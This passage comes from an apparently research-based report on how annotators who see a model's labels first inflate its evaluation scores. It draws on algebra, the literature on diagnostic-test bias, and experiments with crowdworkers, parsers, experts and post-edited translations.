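So far the raters have copied the model equally often whether it was right or wrong. Real raters may be better than that at spotting mistakes, or worse if the model's errors are plausible. Write λR for the adoption rate where the model is right and λW for the adoption rate on errors. If m is the model's accuracy and h is the accuracy of blind raters, then

apparent accuracy = A0 + λR·m(1 − h) + λW·(1 − m)h

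label accuracy = h + λR·m(1 − h) − λW·(1 − m)h

The two formulas differ only in the sign of the last term. Copying a correct label changes the outcome only where the rater would have made a mistake, and in the running example this adds 4.2 points to both the score and label accuracy. Copying a wrong label changes the outcome only where the rater would have been right, so it adds 7.2 points to the score but takes 7.2 points off label accuracy. All of the harm to the labels therefore comes from copying wrong labels, which also gives the model credit for its mistakes.

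Even if raters always adopted the model's correct labels and never its wrong ones, the score would be too high. Label accuracy would reach 94%, but the model's apparent accuracy would be 76%, compared with a true accuracy of 70%. Raters would still make the same mistake as the model by chance on 6% of comments, and they would no longer mislabel comments the model got right, which would have offset this. If raters instead ignored the model when it was right and copied it 30% of the time when it was wrong, the score would be 69.2%, close to the true value, but label accuracy would drop to 72.8%. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to which kind of adoption took place.

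The single λ calculated from A0 and A1 does not separate λR from λW. When the two rates differ, it is their average, with each rate weighted by its share of blind raters' disagreements with the model. In the running example, λR gets 37% of the weight and λW gets 63%. Estimating the two rates separately requires trustworthy answers for at least a sample of items, to identify where the model was wrong.

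On the comments that the model gets wrong, the probability that a rater's label is also wrong is λW + (1 − λW)(1 − h). At an adoption rate of 0.3, this is 44%, compared with 20% for blind raters. Developers often try to correct for unreliable labels by taking the majority label from several raters. With five blind raters, this lowers the error rate on those comments from 20% to about 6%. With five contaminated raters, it lowers the rate only from 44% to about 39%.

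The majority vote also makes the score less accurate. With one contaminated rater per comment, the model's apparent accuracy was 73.4%. With a majority of five, it is about 80%, ten points above the true 70%, even though the accuracy of the labels rises from 77% to 87%. Voting removes most of the raters' independent errors, which had lowered the score, but leaves most of the errors they adopted from the model. With blind raters, the same vote moves the score closer to the truth, from 62% to about 68%.

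When the adoption rate exceeds 0.375, more than half of the labels on the model's errors are wrong, and each additional pair of raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The general threshold is 1 − 1/(2h), which is familiar from the theory of jury voting. At an adoption rate of 0.5, a single rater is wrong on 60% of the comments the model got wrong, and a majority of five is wrong on 68%. Fixing one of the model's errors would then lower its score on average.

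Voting among models has a similar problem. On 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### The same result in the diagnostic literature

Medical statisticians derived much the same algebra for tests whose errors happen to be related. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, split the bias in sensitivity and specificity into two terms. One comes from the reference standard's own errors and is zero or negative for any useful test. The other comes from the covariance between the test and the reference standard, meaning how much more often they are right together than they would be if unrelated. A positive covariance biases the estimates upward.

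For balanced items with equal error rates on both kinds, the formulas that Subtil and colleagues derive reduce to

apparent accuracy − true accuracy = −(1 − g)(2m − 1) + 2c

where g is label accuracy and c is the covariance. Under the copying model, c equals λm(1 − m). In the running example, the model and the label are both right on 60.2% of comments, whereas unrelated errors would give 0.7 × 0.77, or 53.9%, so c is 6.3 points. The reference standard's errors cost the model 9.2 points and the covariance gives back 12.6, for a net gain of 3.4. An unrelated model loses the same 9.2 points and gets nothing back, which is how it ends up at 60.8%. The own-model advantage is the covariance term and nothing else.

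Lu, Platt and Dendukuri (2025), in *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, note that such dependence requires both the index test and the reference standard to be imperfect. The formula is consistent with this, since the covariance disappears when m is 1 and the model has no errors to copy.

Errors can also be related without any copying, as in the whooping cough study that Kohn and colleagues describe. The same can happen when some comments are harder to label than others. Suppose the model is right on 90% of the easier half of the comments and 50% of the harder half, while blind raters are right on 100% and 60%. Their overall accuracies are still 70% and 80%, but they now agree on 70% of comments instead of 62%. Shared difficulty has raised the blind score by as much as an adoption rate of 0.21 did in the original example.

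*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) includes a constructed example that shows how large the covariance term can get. In the example, blood culture, the usual reference standard for typhoid, misses half of all cases but never gives a false positive, and a new test has a true sensitivity of 80%. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, comparing the new test with blood culture gives the correct 80%, because a reference standard without false positives does not distort sensitivity. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, the new test appears to be 96% sensitive.

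The direction of the bias is less certain when positive and negative cases are not equally common. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, disputed the view that positively related errors always make a test look too good. They considered a test and a reference standard that each had 80% sensitivity and specificity, with moderately related errors. The test's estimated sensitivity was too low when the disease was rare and too high when it was common, and the reverse was true of its specificity.

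For example, if only 10% of the comments are abusive and everything else stays the same, the model's apparent accuracy at an adoption rate of 0.3 is still 73.4%. But its apparent sensitivity is 63%, below the true 70%, and its apparent specificity is about 78%. A developer of a filter for rare abuse could see the low sensitivity and wrongly conclude that the model had not influenced the raters.

### Why standard corrections fail

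*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the usual formula for correcting a model's score when humans grade its answers and their error rates are known. Let s be the probability that a rater marks a right answer as right, and α the probability that they mark a wrong answer as right. If the share of answers marked right is r, the model's true accuracy is (r − α) / (s − α).

With blind raters in the running example, s is 0.8 and α is 0.2, so the correction turns the observed 62% into (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6, or exactly 70%. If a developer measures the raters' reliability in a blind test and uses those rates to correct the contaminated score, the result is (0.734 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 89%, for a model that is right 70% of the time. The correction assumes that rater error has lowered the score, so it raises a figure that was already too high.

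The formula still holds when raters can see the model's labels. In that case s is 0.86 and α is 0.44, and the formula returns 70% again. But α is then the rate at which raters accept the model's mistakes while looking at its output, so somebody has to measure it under those conditions. The correction also becomes less precise, because copying reduces s − α from 0.6 to 0.42, and dividing by a smaller difference magnifies sampling error more. If raters copied every label, the difference would be zero and their labels would contain no information about the model's accuracy.

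Simulations by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, show the same weakness in medical corrections. One established method recovered the true sensitivity and specificity well when the errors were conditionally independent, except where the disease was very rare or very common. Every method tested performed poorly when the errors were clearly related. They also reanalysed a study of 261 patients with HIV, in which a cell test for precancerous changes was compared with biopsy. Correcting for biopsy errors under the independence assumption raised the cell test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%. That corrected estimate is too high if the two tests tend to miss the same patients.

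A good design can make independence more plausible. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, correct for errors in both the reference standard and the interpretation of the test, assuming that the interpreters do not influence one another. They apply the method to brain-wave recordings from emergency patients. One specialist read each recording with full access to the patient's medical information, and two others later read it without that information or the technician's notes. The corrected specificity of the blinded readings still ranged from 64% to 81%, depending on how accurate Omurtag and Fenton assumed the original reading to be.

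### What the calculation assumes

The numbers in the running example depend on having two equally common labels with equal error rates. With more labels, two wrong answers need not match. If there are four options and wrong choices are random, blind agreement falls from 62% to 58%, and the apparent accuracy at an adoption rate of 0.3 is 70.6%. The basic formula for λ still holds because it uses the measured blind agreement, whatever produced it.

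The claims about label accuracy also assume that each item has one true label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labels as noisy readings of a truth, but allows that truth to differ between annotators on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. For those tasks, λ still measures how far the model moved the raters, but "right 70% of the time" has no single meaning.

The majority-vote figures assume that each rater decides independently whether to copy the model's label. If instead some labels are so plausible that all five raters copy them, and nobody copies the rest, the majority is wrong on 34% of the model's errors rather than 39%. However, hiring more raters could then never bring the figure below 30%.

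The most doubtful assumption is that a rater who does not copy judges exactly as a blind rater would. Seeing the model's label may prompt raters to look again and notice a real mistake of their own. Suppose this raises their accuracy from 80% to 90% on all comments, and nobody copies. Agreement with the model rises from 62% to 66%, and the formula gives an adoption rate of about 0.11. But on the comments the model gets wrong, the share of wrong labels falls from 20% to 10%, whereas copying would have raised it.

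## What medical studies show about the size of the bias

The algebra gives the error in the score for a given adoption rate, but measuring that rate requires observing people. Medical researchers have mostly looked for the effects of adoption indirectly, by comparing flawed and sound studies of the same test.

### Comparing flawed and sound studies

A meta-analysis pools studies of one test, and usually only some of those studies have a given design flaw. Dividing the diagnostic odds ratio in the studies with the flaw by the ratio in those without it gives the relative diagnostic odds ratio. A value of 1.0 means the flaw made no difference, and a higher value means the flawed studies reported better accuracy. One meta-analysis seldom contains enough flawed studies for a reliable estimate, so researchers fit a regression to many meta-analyses at once. The regression estimates each flaw's average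 effect on the logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio, adjusting for a study's other flaws and for how readily it counted a result as positive.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, did this for 31 meta-analyses containing 487 studies. The tests ranged from questions and physical signs to laboratory tests and scans. They could analyse 13 of the 15 design features they considered, and only one study was sound on all of them.

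In 24 studies, the index test was part of the reference standard, a flaw called incorporation. The relative diagnostic odds ratio for incorporation was 1.4 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.8), so the data are compatible with incorporation nearly tripling the diagnostic odds ratio, leaving it unchanged, or lowering it. The relative ratio was 1.1 (0.8 to 1.6) for single-blind or unblinded reading and 1.6 (0.9 to 2.9) for differential verification, where some patients get a different reference standard.

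An earlier comparison by Lijmer and colleagues (1999), *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, gave somewhat larger estimates for the last two. Pavlou and colleagues set the results side by side:

| Design flaw | Flawed studies in Rutjes and colleagues | Relative diagnostic odds ratio in Rutjes and colleagues | Relative diagnostic odds ratio in Lijmer and colleagues |
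|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | 24 | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) | Not studied |
| Lack of blinding | 187 | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) |
| Differential verification | 99 | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) |
| Partial verification | 34 | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) | 1.0 (0.8–1.3) |
| Severe cases compared with healthy people | 5 | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) |

The two comparisons are independent, because Rutjes and colleagues left out every meta-analysis that Lijmer and colleagues had used. Rutjes and colleagues had 269 more studies, yet their intervals are wider. They attribute this to their method, which, unlike the earlier one, let a flaw's effect vary between meta-analyses. Lijmer and colleagues' intervals, in the last column, are therefore probably too narrow.

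The invented test in the table of 200 patients had 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity and a diagnostic odds ratio of 36. A relative ratio of 1.4 would raise that odds ratio to about 50. If the increase is shared evenly between the two groups of patients, sensitivity rises to about 83% and specificity to about 91%. If specificity stays at 90%, sensitivity rises to about 85%. With an even split, a relative ratio of 2.8, the top of the interval, would raise sensitivity to roughly 87% and specificity to 94%, while 0.7, the bottom, would lower them to 77% and 88%.

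The same table can convert these ratios into adoption rates, again assuming that the doctor's independent diagnoses are all correct. A relative ratio of 1.4 corresponds to an adoption rate of about 0.14, and 2.8 to about 0.37. The estimate of 1.1 for lack of blinding corresponds to 0.04, and the top of its interval to about 0.18. These are rough conversions for a single invented test, but they show that the data could fit both doctors who never copied the index test and doctors who copied it in one case out of six.

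### What the systematic reviews found

In *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy*, Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues (2004) reviewed 55 studies of how design flaws affect results. None had examined incorporation bias, and the evidence on review bias was limited.

*Updating QUADAS*, a report the same group prepared while revising its checklist, extended the search to April 2010 and brought the total to 101 studies. Of the two reviews that had examined incorporation by then, one found no association with accuracy and the other found higher sensitivity but lower specificity. A few reviews had looked at what happens when the person applying the reference standard knows the index test's result. One found no effect, one higher sensitivity and another higher overall accuracy.

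The journal version, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013), covered studies found up to October 2011. Its list of flaws with consistent evidence of an effect includes partial and differential verification but not incorporation or review bias. Their absence is weak evidence that these two biases hardly matter, because it rests on so few studies, and the simulations and design problems below suggest other reasons why researchers found so little.

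### A marker that was already part of the diagnosis

Simulation can measure the bias despite the shortage of studies, because the researcher sets the test's true accuracy and can compare each study design's estimate with it. Karch, Koch and colleagues (2016), in *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies*, simulated the evaluation of 14-3-3, a protein in spinal fluid that doctors use to diagnose Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. Only an autopsy can confirm the diagnosis, and few patients have one. Doctors diagnose living patients using three criteria, which are rapidly progressing dementia, at least two of four symptoms, and a positive result on at least one of three tests. 14-3-3 has been one of those tests since 1998, so a study that checks it against these criteria is partly checking it against itself.

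In the scenario that Karch and colleagues considered most realistic, 10% of 5,000 patients had the disease, and 14-3-3 had a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 70%. The criteria were right for 90% of patients with the disease and 90% of those without it. Checking 14-3-3 against the criteria overstated its sensitivity and specificity by roughly five percentage points each. Of the 4,500 patients without the disease, 14-3-3 was wrongly positive in 1,350. The criteria were also wrong in about 400 of these, and most of the rise in specificity came from counting those 400 false positives as correct detections.

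Across all 378 scenarios, the error in specificity reached 20 points. Estimated sensitivity ranged from 26 points too low to 24 points too high, and was too high in more than three quarters of the scenarios. It was too low when 14-3-3 rarely gave false alarms. In those scenarios, the criteria wrongly classified some healthy patients as ill, and the study counted their correct negative 14-3-3 results as misses. Walter and colleagues described this effect for rare diseases.

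These figures depend on an assumed correlation of 0.8 between 14-3-3 and the criteria, which Karch and colleagues based on German surveillance data. They note that their results don't cover tests that play a smaller part in the diagnosis.

Using only autopsied patients removes the incorporation but can make specificity look too low. Karch and colleagues assumed that doctors and families were more likely to seek an autopsy when 14-3-3 and the criteria disagreed, and least likely when both were negative. Sensitivity then came out nearly right, but specificity was more than 20 percentage points too low in the realistic scenario. *Prion-specific and surrogate CSF biomarkers in Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* reports a similar gap in real patients. The specificity of 14-3-3 was 83.3% among all patients and 62.7% among those with a definite diagnosis, while sensitivity stayed at about 83%. The true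 specificity may lie between the two, though the patients with a definite diagnosis could also have been harder to diagnose.

The error matters most when researchers compare tests. Karch and colleagues discuss an American study of autopsied patients that compared 14-3-3 with another protein, tau. Doctors and families had received the 14-3-3 results but not the tau results, so only 14-3-3 could influence who had an autopsy. The study estimated the specificity of 14-3-3 at 40%. If the true figure was 70%, as in the simulation, another test with a specificity of 50% would have looked better than 14-3-3 despite being much worse. Selecting patients this way penalized the test whose results the doctors had seen, much as choosing questions that a model failed penalizes that model.

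Removing the index test from the reference standard is an obvious remedy, but it can make the standard miss more cases. *Accuracy of diagnosis criteria in patients with suspected diagnosis of sporadic Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* assessed the criteria against autopsy in France. Including the 14-3-3 test raised their sensitivity from 56.1% to 82.4% but lowered their specificity from 95.6% to 75.6%. Researchers who dropped 14-3-3 would have a more independent standard, but it would miss nearly half of the patients with the disease. Keeping 14-3-3 would catch more of them, but the test itself would cause many of the additional false positives.

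### Why the averages are small and imprecise

The 24 studies with incorporation came from eight meta-analyses, an average of three in each. With so few studies, a handful of unusual ones can change the estimate substantially. There are many more studies for estimating the effect of blinding, but many reported it poorly. Of the 487 studies, 216 did not report whether the readers were blinded, and only 84 reported blinding in both directions. The studies that did not report blinding had a relative ratio of 0.9, which is hard to interpret because some of them were presumably blinded and others were not.

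Even the 187 studies classed as single-blind or unblinded do not measure review bias cleanly, because they mix influence in two directions. In some, the person reading the index test knew the reference standard's result, which in AI would be like showing the model the answer key. In others, the index test could have influenced the diagnosis. We can therefore learn little from their average about how much a model's label influences a rater.

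The choice of measure may also hide some of the effect. Rutjes et al. and Pavlou et al. warn that the diagnostic odds ratio can stay the same when a flaw raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, or the reverse. One of the two reviews of incorporation found such a pattern.

Finally, the averages combine objective reference standards, which knowledge of the index test result could hardly affect, with subjective ones, which it could easily affect. The meta-analyses included ultrasound screening for Down syndrome, which a chromosome test can confirm, and a questionnaire for alcohol dependence, which usually takes an interview to diagnose. Rutjes and colleagues did not estimate the effect of blinding separately for objective and subjective standards. If unblinded reading had no effect in three quarters of the meta-analyses and multiplied the diagnostic odds ratio by about 1.5 in the rest, the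 average would be 1.1, the same as they found.

We can't tell from their data whether unblinded reading has a small effect everywhere or a larger one in a minority of settings. They estimated how much each flaw's effect varied between meta-analyses, and the variance was 0.0 for both blinding and incorporation. That seems to count against the second possibility, but they reported the variance to one decimal place, on a logarithmic scale. The mixture just described has a variance of about 0.03, which would also appear as 0.0.

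### What carries over to AI labels

The direction of the bias in medical studies applies to human feedback too, but relative to blind labels rather than to the truth. The regressions compare flawed studies with sounder ones, which is like comparing contaminated labels with blind labels. In the running example, copying raised the model's score by 11.4 points, but the resulting score was only 3.4 points above its true accuracy. Sensitivity or specificity alone can still be below its true value, as in some of the simulations.

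The bias's dependence on subjective judgement should carry over to feedback labels too, although the evidence for it comes mainly from outside these regressions. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a systematic review of treatment trials, found that bias was on average greatest for subjective outcomes. In one comparison it cites, trials with unblinded assessors or unclear blinding exaggerated the benefit of treatment relative to blinded trials, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96), where values below 1.0 mean exaggeration. The parallel is only partial, because those assessors knew which treatment a patient had received, not what a test had concluded. Still, the finding fits what Worster and Carpenter argued about physicians' judgement.

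For AI, this suggests that contamination is small when the label records whether a program passed a fixed set of tests, and larger when a rater judges whether a summary is faithful or a reply is harmful. Much human feedback consists of judgements like these, so a low average bias across medical studies is only weak evidence that contamination of human feedback is small.

The figure of 1.4 does not carry over to AI data. The same ratio changes different models' scores by different amounts. If a model scores 62% on both classes against blind labels, a ratio of 1.4 raises its score to about 66%, but if it scores 95%, the increase is less than one point. More importantly, the ratio depends on how often people copy, and doctors who have a patient's history, examination and other results may copy more or less often than a rater who has only a comment and a suggested label. In the running example,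 an adoption rate of 0.3 multiplies the diagnostic odds ratio by about 2.9, slightly more than the top of the interval for incorporation. Only experiments with people labelling AI data can establish whether 0.3 is a realistic rate for them.

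## Experiments in which annotators saw the model's labels first

Several research groups have had some people label data blind and others label it after seeing a model's output. Four of these experiments allow an estimate of the adoption rate, and the estimates range from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8, so the 0.3 in the running example was on the low side. In a few other experiments, the model's output did little harm or even improved the labels.

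### Crowdworkers and suggested themes

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara had 410 crowdworkers make over 7,000 annotations. Most of the work used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each excerpt by ticking whichever of 20 themes applied, such as family and friends influencing a health decision. A theme counted if at least three people ticked it.

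A control group worked without suggestions. Three groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, one as a plain list under the excerpt, one as the same list with a note that it came from AI, and one as answers already highlighted on the form. Another group saw a plain list from Llama 3.1, an open model.

The researchers scored the models by F1, which, unlike accuracy, gives no credit for themes that a model rightly leaves out. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's labels that the reference standard confirms, with recall, which is another name for sensitivity. If P is precision and R is recall,

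F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 lies between 0 and 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. In the invented table of 200 patients, precision is 64 out of 76, or 84%, and recall is 80%, so F1 is 0.82. If the doctor adopts the test's result in half of the disputed cases, F1 rises to 0.91.

GPT-4's F1 averaged 0.47 over the 20 themes when measured against blind labels, and 0.79 when measured against labels from people who had seen its plain list. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its own suggestions. GPT-4's score rose on 19 of the 20 themes, and tended to rise most where it had agreed least with blind annotators. For example, its F1 went from 0.28 to 0.82 on trust in community organizations, but stayed at 0.81 on discussion of life after the pandemic.

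A simpler measure is the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that the crowd also chose. The blind crowd chose 40% of them, and the crowds that saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the form presented them. By the formula for λ, the crowds that saw the suggestions adopted 68% to 78% of those that a blind crowd would have rejected.

Individual annotators probably adopted fewer suggestions than that, because majority voting amplifies adoption. Suppose 30% of blind annotators would tick a certain suggested theme. A majority of five would then choose it only 16% of the time. If each annotator adopts the suggestion with probability 0.5, the share who tick it rises to 65%, and the majority chooses it 76% of the time. The adoption rate is then 0.5 for individuals but 0.72 for the majority vote, so the results are compatible with individuals adopting suggestions about half the time.

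Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them, and the crowd still chose more than 80% of the suggestions. In the group that saw the suggestions already highlighted, which was the strongest presentation, 38% of GPT-4's suggestions were chosen by all five annotators, compared with 8% in the blind group. Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per excerpt) than without them (54 seconds), though the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which took time and may have drawn more attention to them. The assisted annotators felt more confident about their work.

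Apart from the blind labels, Schroeder and colleagues scored each model only against labels that it had influenced. Without Llama's score on the GPT-4-assisted labels, nobody can tell how much of the rise was specific to the model that assisted and how much any similar model would have gained. A similar model could have gained considerably, because Llama's F1 was 0.62 when GPT-4's labels were treated as the truth, which means the two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with people.

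The other limit is that 0.47 is not GPT-4's true accuracy, because the blind annotators' labels used as the reference standard were noisy. In a preliminary test, agreement among blind annotators was low to medium, depending on the theme. Even a perfect labeller would lose points against such labels, and a second group of blind annotators might not have scored much higher than GPT-4. Some of the suggestions that people adopted were presumably themes they would otherwise have overlooked. The experiment shows that the labels moved a long way towards the model's, but it can't show how many of those changes were mistakes.

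The shift in the labels matters to anyone who uses them for research, whichever set was right. Annotators working blind marked 4 of the 200 excerpts as showing people basing a health decision on data, compared with 19 when annotators worked with GPT-4's plain list.

### Two parsers and three gold standards

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) reports an experiment with a more informative design. Yevgeni Berzak and colleagues scored each of two parsers against labels made from its own output, labels made from the other parser's output, and labels made without either.

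The experiment used 360 sentences, with 6,979 words, from essays by learners of English. The annotators were five students who had trained for two months and then annotated similar sentences for another five. Roles were assigned at random for each sentence. One student annotated it from scratch and a second reviewed the result, producing the human gold standard. A third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. Reviewers did not know whether they were checking a person's work or a program's, and the form required them to actively approve each word so that they could not skip any.

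The main measure is the labelled attachment score, the percentage of words that a parser attaches to the right head (the word each one depends on) with the right grammatical relation. In "you need help", for instance, "help" depends on "need" and is its object.

| Gold standard | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation, reviewed | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo output, corrected | 89.16 | 84.86 |
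| RBG output, corrected | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers score almost equally against the human gold standard. Turbo leads by 4.30 points on labels made by correcting its own output, and RBG leads by 3.45 points on labels made by correcting its own. The average of these leads, 3.88 points, is the own-model advantage. A developer with only one of the corrected gold standards would have concluded that the parser used to produce it was clearly better.

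Each parser also scored higher on labels made from the other parser's output than on the human labels, by 2.81 points for RBG and 2.13 for Turbo. This shared shift averages 2.47 points. Together, the two effects account for the whole average rise of 6.35 points in a parser's score on labels made from its own output.

Berzak and colleagues report the rise as an "error reduction", the share of a parser's errors against the human gold standard that disappear when it is scored against the corrected one. It is calculated with the same formula as λ. For Turbo, it is (89.16 − 82.29) / (100 − 82.29), or 39%. The term is a little misleading, because Turbo's output stayed the same and only the labels changed. The reduction is 32% for RBG, and for part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb, it is 49% with both programs.

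The simple copying model fits these figures fairly well. The parsers agree with each other on 87% of words, more often than either agrees with the human gold standard, so a reviewer who copies one parser also moves the labels towards the other. With adoption rates of 0.39 and 0.32, the copying model predicts an own-model advantage of 4.5 points and a shared shift of 1.8 points. The actual advantage was smaller and the actual shift was larger. That would happen if reviewers were more likely to leave an annotation unchanged when both parsers would have produced it, perhaps because it was more plausible or because it was right.

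The fifth student then acted as judge, ranking the versions wherever they differed without knowing where each had come from. Judges preferred the human version of a word's head to the Turbo-based version 64% of the time and to the RBG-based version 61% of the time. For grammatical relations, the figures were 61.5% and 58%. The human labels had an advantage because two people had worked on them and only one on each of the others.

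Judges chose the human version 74% to 85% of the time when a reviewer had approved something that only one of the parsers proposed, but only 52% to 58% of the time, slightly above chance, when both parsers had proposed it. So the own-model advantage came mostly from mistakes that reviewers had let through, while the parsers may have deserved a good part of the shared shift.

### Trained experts

Experts might resist a model's suggestions better than crowdworkers do. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) tested this with four specialists in international policy. Each labelled one interview transcript about AI policy in India unaided and another with GPT-4's suggestions visible, choosing from 20 topics for every paragraph.

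GPT-4's precision rose from 44.0% when measured against the blind labels to 71.4% against the assisted labels, and its recall rose from 57.7% to 79.5%. Its F1 rose from about 0.50 to about 0.75, close to the change seen with crowdworkers. The precision figures imply that experts adopted 49% of the suggestions they would otherwise have rejected. About the same rate would explain the behaviour of individual crowdworkers.

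The experts worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute compared with 96 without them, excluding one person who was often interrupted. But the study was very small, with only four people and four transcripts. GPT-4's precision rose from 31% to 85% on one transcript but only from 68% to 71% on another, and each change also reflects a difference between two experts.

In an earlier stage of the same study, the experts drew up the list of topics. Two of them worked unaided and arrived at 27 topics. The two who started from GPT-4's list of 22 ended with 12, mostly by merging and deleting its entries rather than adding their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20. GPT-4 had missed five of these, including policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping even though it came up in only a small part of the interviews. Suggestions can therefore influence which categories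 exist before anyone assigns them, and comparing labels would not reveal a category missing from the list.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on systems that answer questions and cite their sources. Professional assessors trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged whether a cited passage supported a sentence fully, partly or not at all. GPT-4o judged the same pairs. The assessors agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of 6,742 pairs when they couldn't see its verdict, and on 72% of 4,165 pairs when they could.

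The adoption rate was 0.36 if the two sets of pairs were equally difficult. But the sets came from different questions, 22 in one condition and 14 in the other, so easier questions could account for some of the rise. Even with GPT-4o's verdicts in front of them, the assessors found no support for 31% of sentences, while GPT-4o labeled 19% as having none.

GPT-4o may have been right more often than the assessors. In a follow-up study of their disagreements, an independent judge reassessed 537 randomly sampled pairs. In one comparison, the judge agreed weakly with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa of 0.27) and even less with the original assessors (0.07). Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adopting GPT-4o's verdicts may therefore have improved the labels, although a single judge is weak evidence for this. Even if the labels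 improved, the 72% would not be an independent measure of GPT-4o's performance.

### Which mistakes people catch

None of these experiments had reference answers reliable enough to show whether the labels annotators adopted were correct. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) did, because the researchers planted the errors themselves. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a value "according to the AI". The researchers had written these values, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same task.

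People caught 82% of typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts. Only 21% of people accepted one correct value that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know those rules.

Everyone in this experiment saw a suggestion, so it cannot provide an adoption rate, because some of those who missed an error might have made the same mistake unaided. If people who don't copy the suggestion judge as they would have without it, the share of missed errors is an upper limit on the adoption rate on errors. The limit is 0.18 for spelling errors and 0.69 for errors about the rules. People can evidently be good at catching a model's slips and poor at catching its misunderstandings, which are usually the most important errors to find in an evaluation.

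Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small, or participants may already have been doing their best. It also didn't matter whether the first three values were all right or all wrong, although the researchers had expected early mistakes to make people more wary.

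People marked fewer values as wrong when they had to type in the right value for each one. They missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy hardly changed (68% when they had to type corrections and 66% when they didn't). The same incentive to accept a suggestion exists in any form where accepting it takes no effort and changing it takes several clicks.

About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The more sceptical they were, the more errors they caught and the more accurate they were overall, even though they also rejected more correct values. This held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. This is a correlation, so making people more sceptical may not make them more accurate. But a developer who recruits raters from its own enthusiastic users should probably expect them to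 adopt more of the model's labels.

### Translations made by correcting a machine

Translation companies have long had people correct a machine's output instead of translating from scratch, and the corrected text often becomes the reference for testing later systems. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) compared 24,220 such English-to-Hindi translations at Amazon with two machine outputs. One was the older system's output, which the translator had corrected, and the other came from a newer model whose output the translator had never seen. The corrected text was closer to the older system's version 55.3% of the time and to the newer model's 23.7% of the time, and the rest were ties.

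This comparison has no blind group. Translators working from scratch might also have written closer to the older system's style, for instance if they also tended to use formal words. So the gap is an upper estimate of the machine draft's effect.

The effect on scores is clearer. The work aimed to improve the newer model, and one version passed every quality check 14.9 percentage points more often than before, according to an automated judge. Professional translators who checked a sample put the gain at 13.8 points. Yet that version's BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with the reference, fell from 37.4 to 36.4. Another version, which learned to imitate the corrected translations, gained 8.4 BLEU points but passed every check only 1.8 percentage points more often.

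Dhaipule and colleagues give the example of the English word "enter". The company's style guide calls for the English word in Hindi script, which is how people talk, but the references use a formal Hindi verb, so a system that follows the guide loses points. In the earlier examples, contaminated labels gave an undeserved lead to the model whose output people had seen. Here that model had already been replaced, but the references still reflected its habits, and a better model scored lower as a result.

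### Experiments that found little harm or better labels

The classic evidence in favour of pre-filled labels comes from the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text with grammatical annotations that Marcus, Marcinkiewicz and Santorini described in 1993. As Berzak and colleagues recount, annotators who tagged parts of speech from scratch agreed on 92.8% of words, while those who corrected a tagging program's output agreed on 96.5%. Correcting was also much faster and produced better tags, judged against a further independent annotation. Projects in German, French, Arabic and many other languages then adopted the method.

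The rise in agreement is poor evidence of quality, because two people who correct the same output agree whenever they both overlook the same mistake. The comparison with an independent annotation is better evidence. It contradicts the blind judges' preference for human labels in the parser experiment, but the two studies compared different kinds of labels. The Penn Treebank's annotators were new to the work, and nobody had reviewed their tags from scratch. Correcting a good program's output may well produce better labels than one inexperienced person does, but worse labels than two experienced people do.

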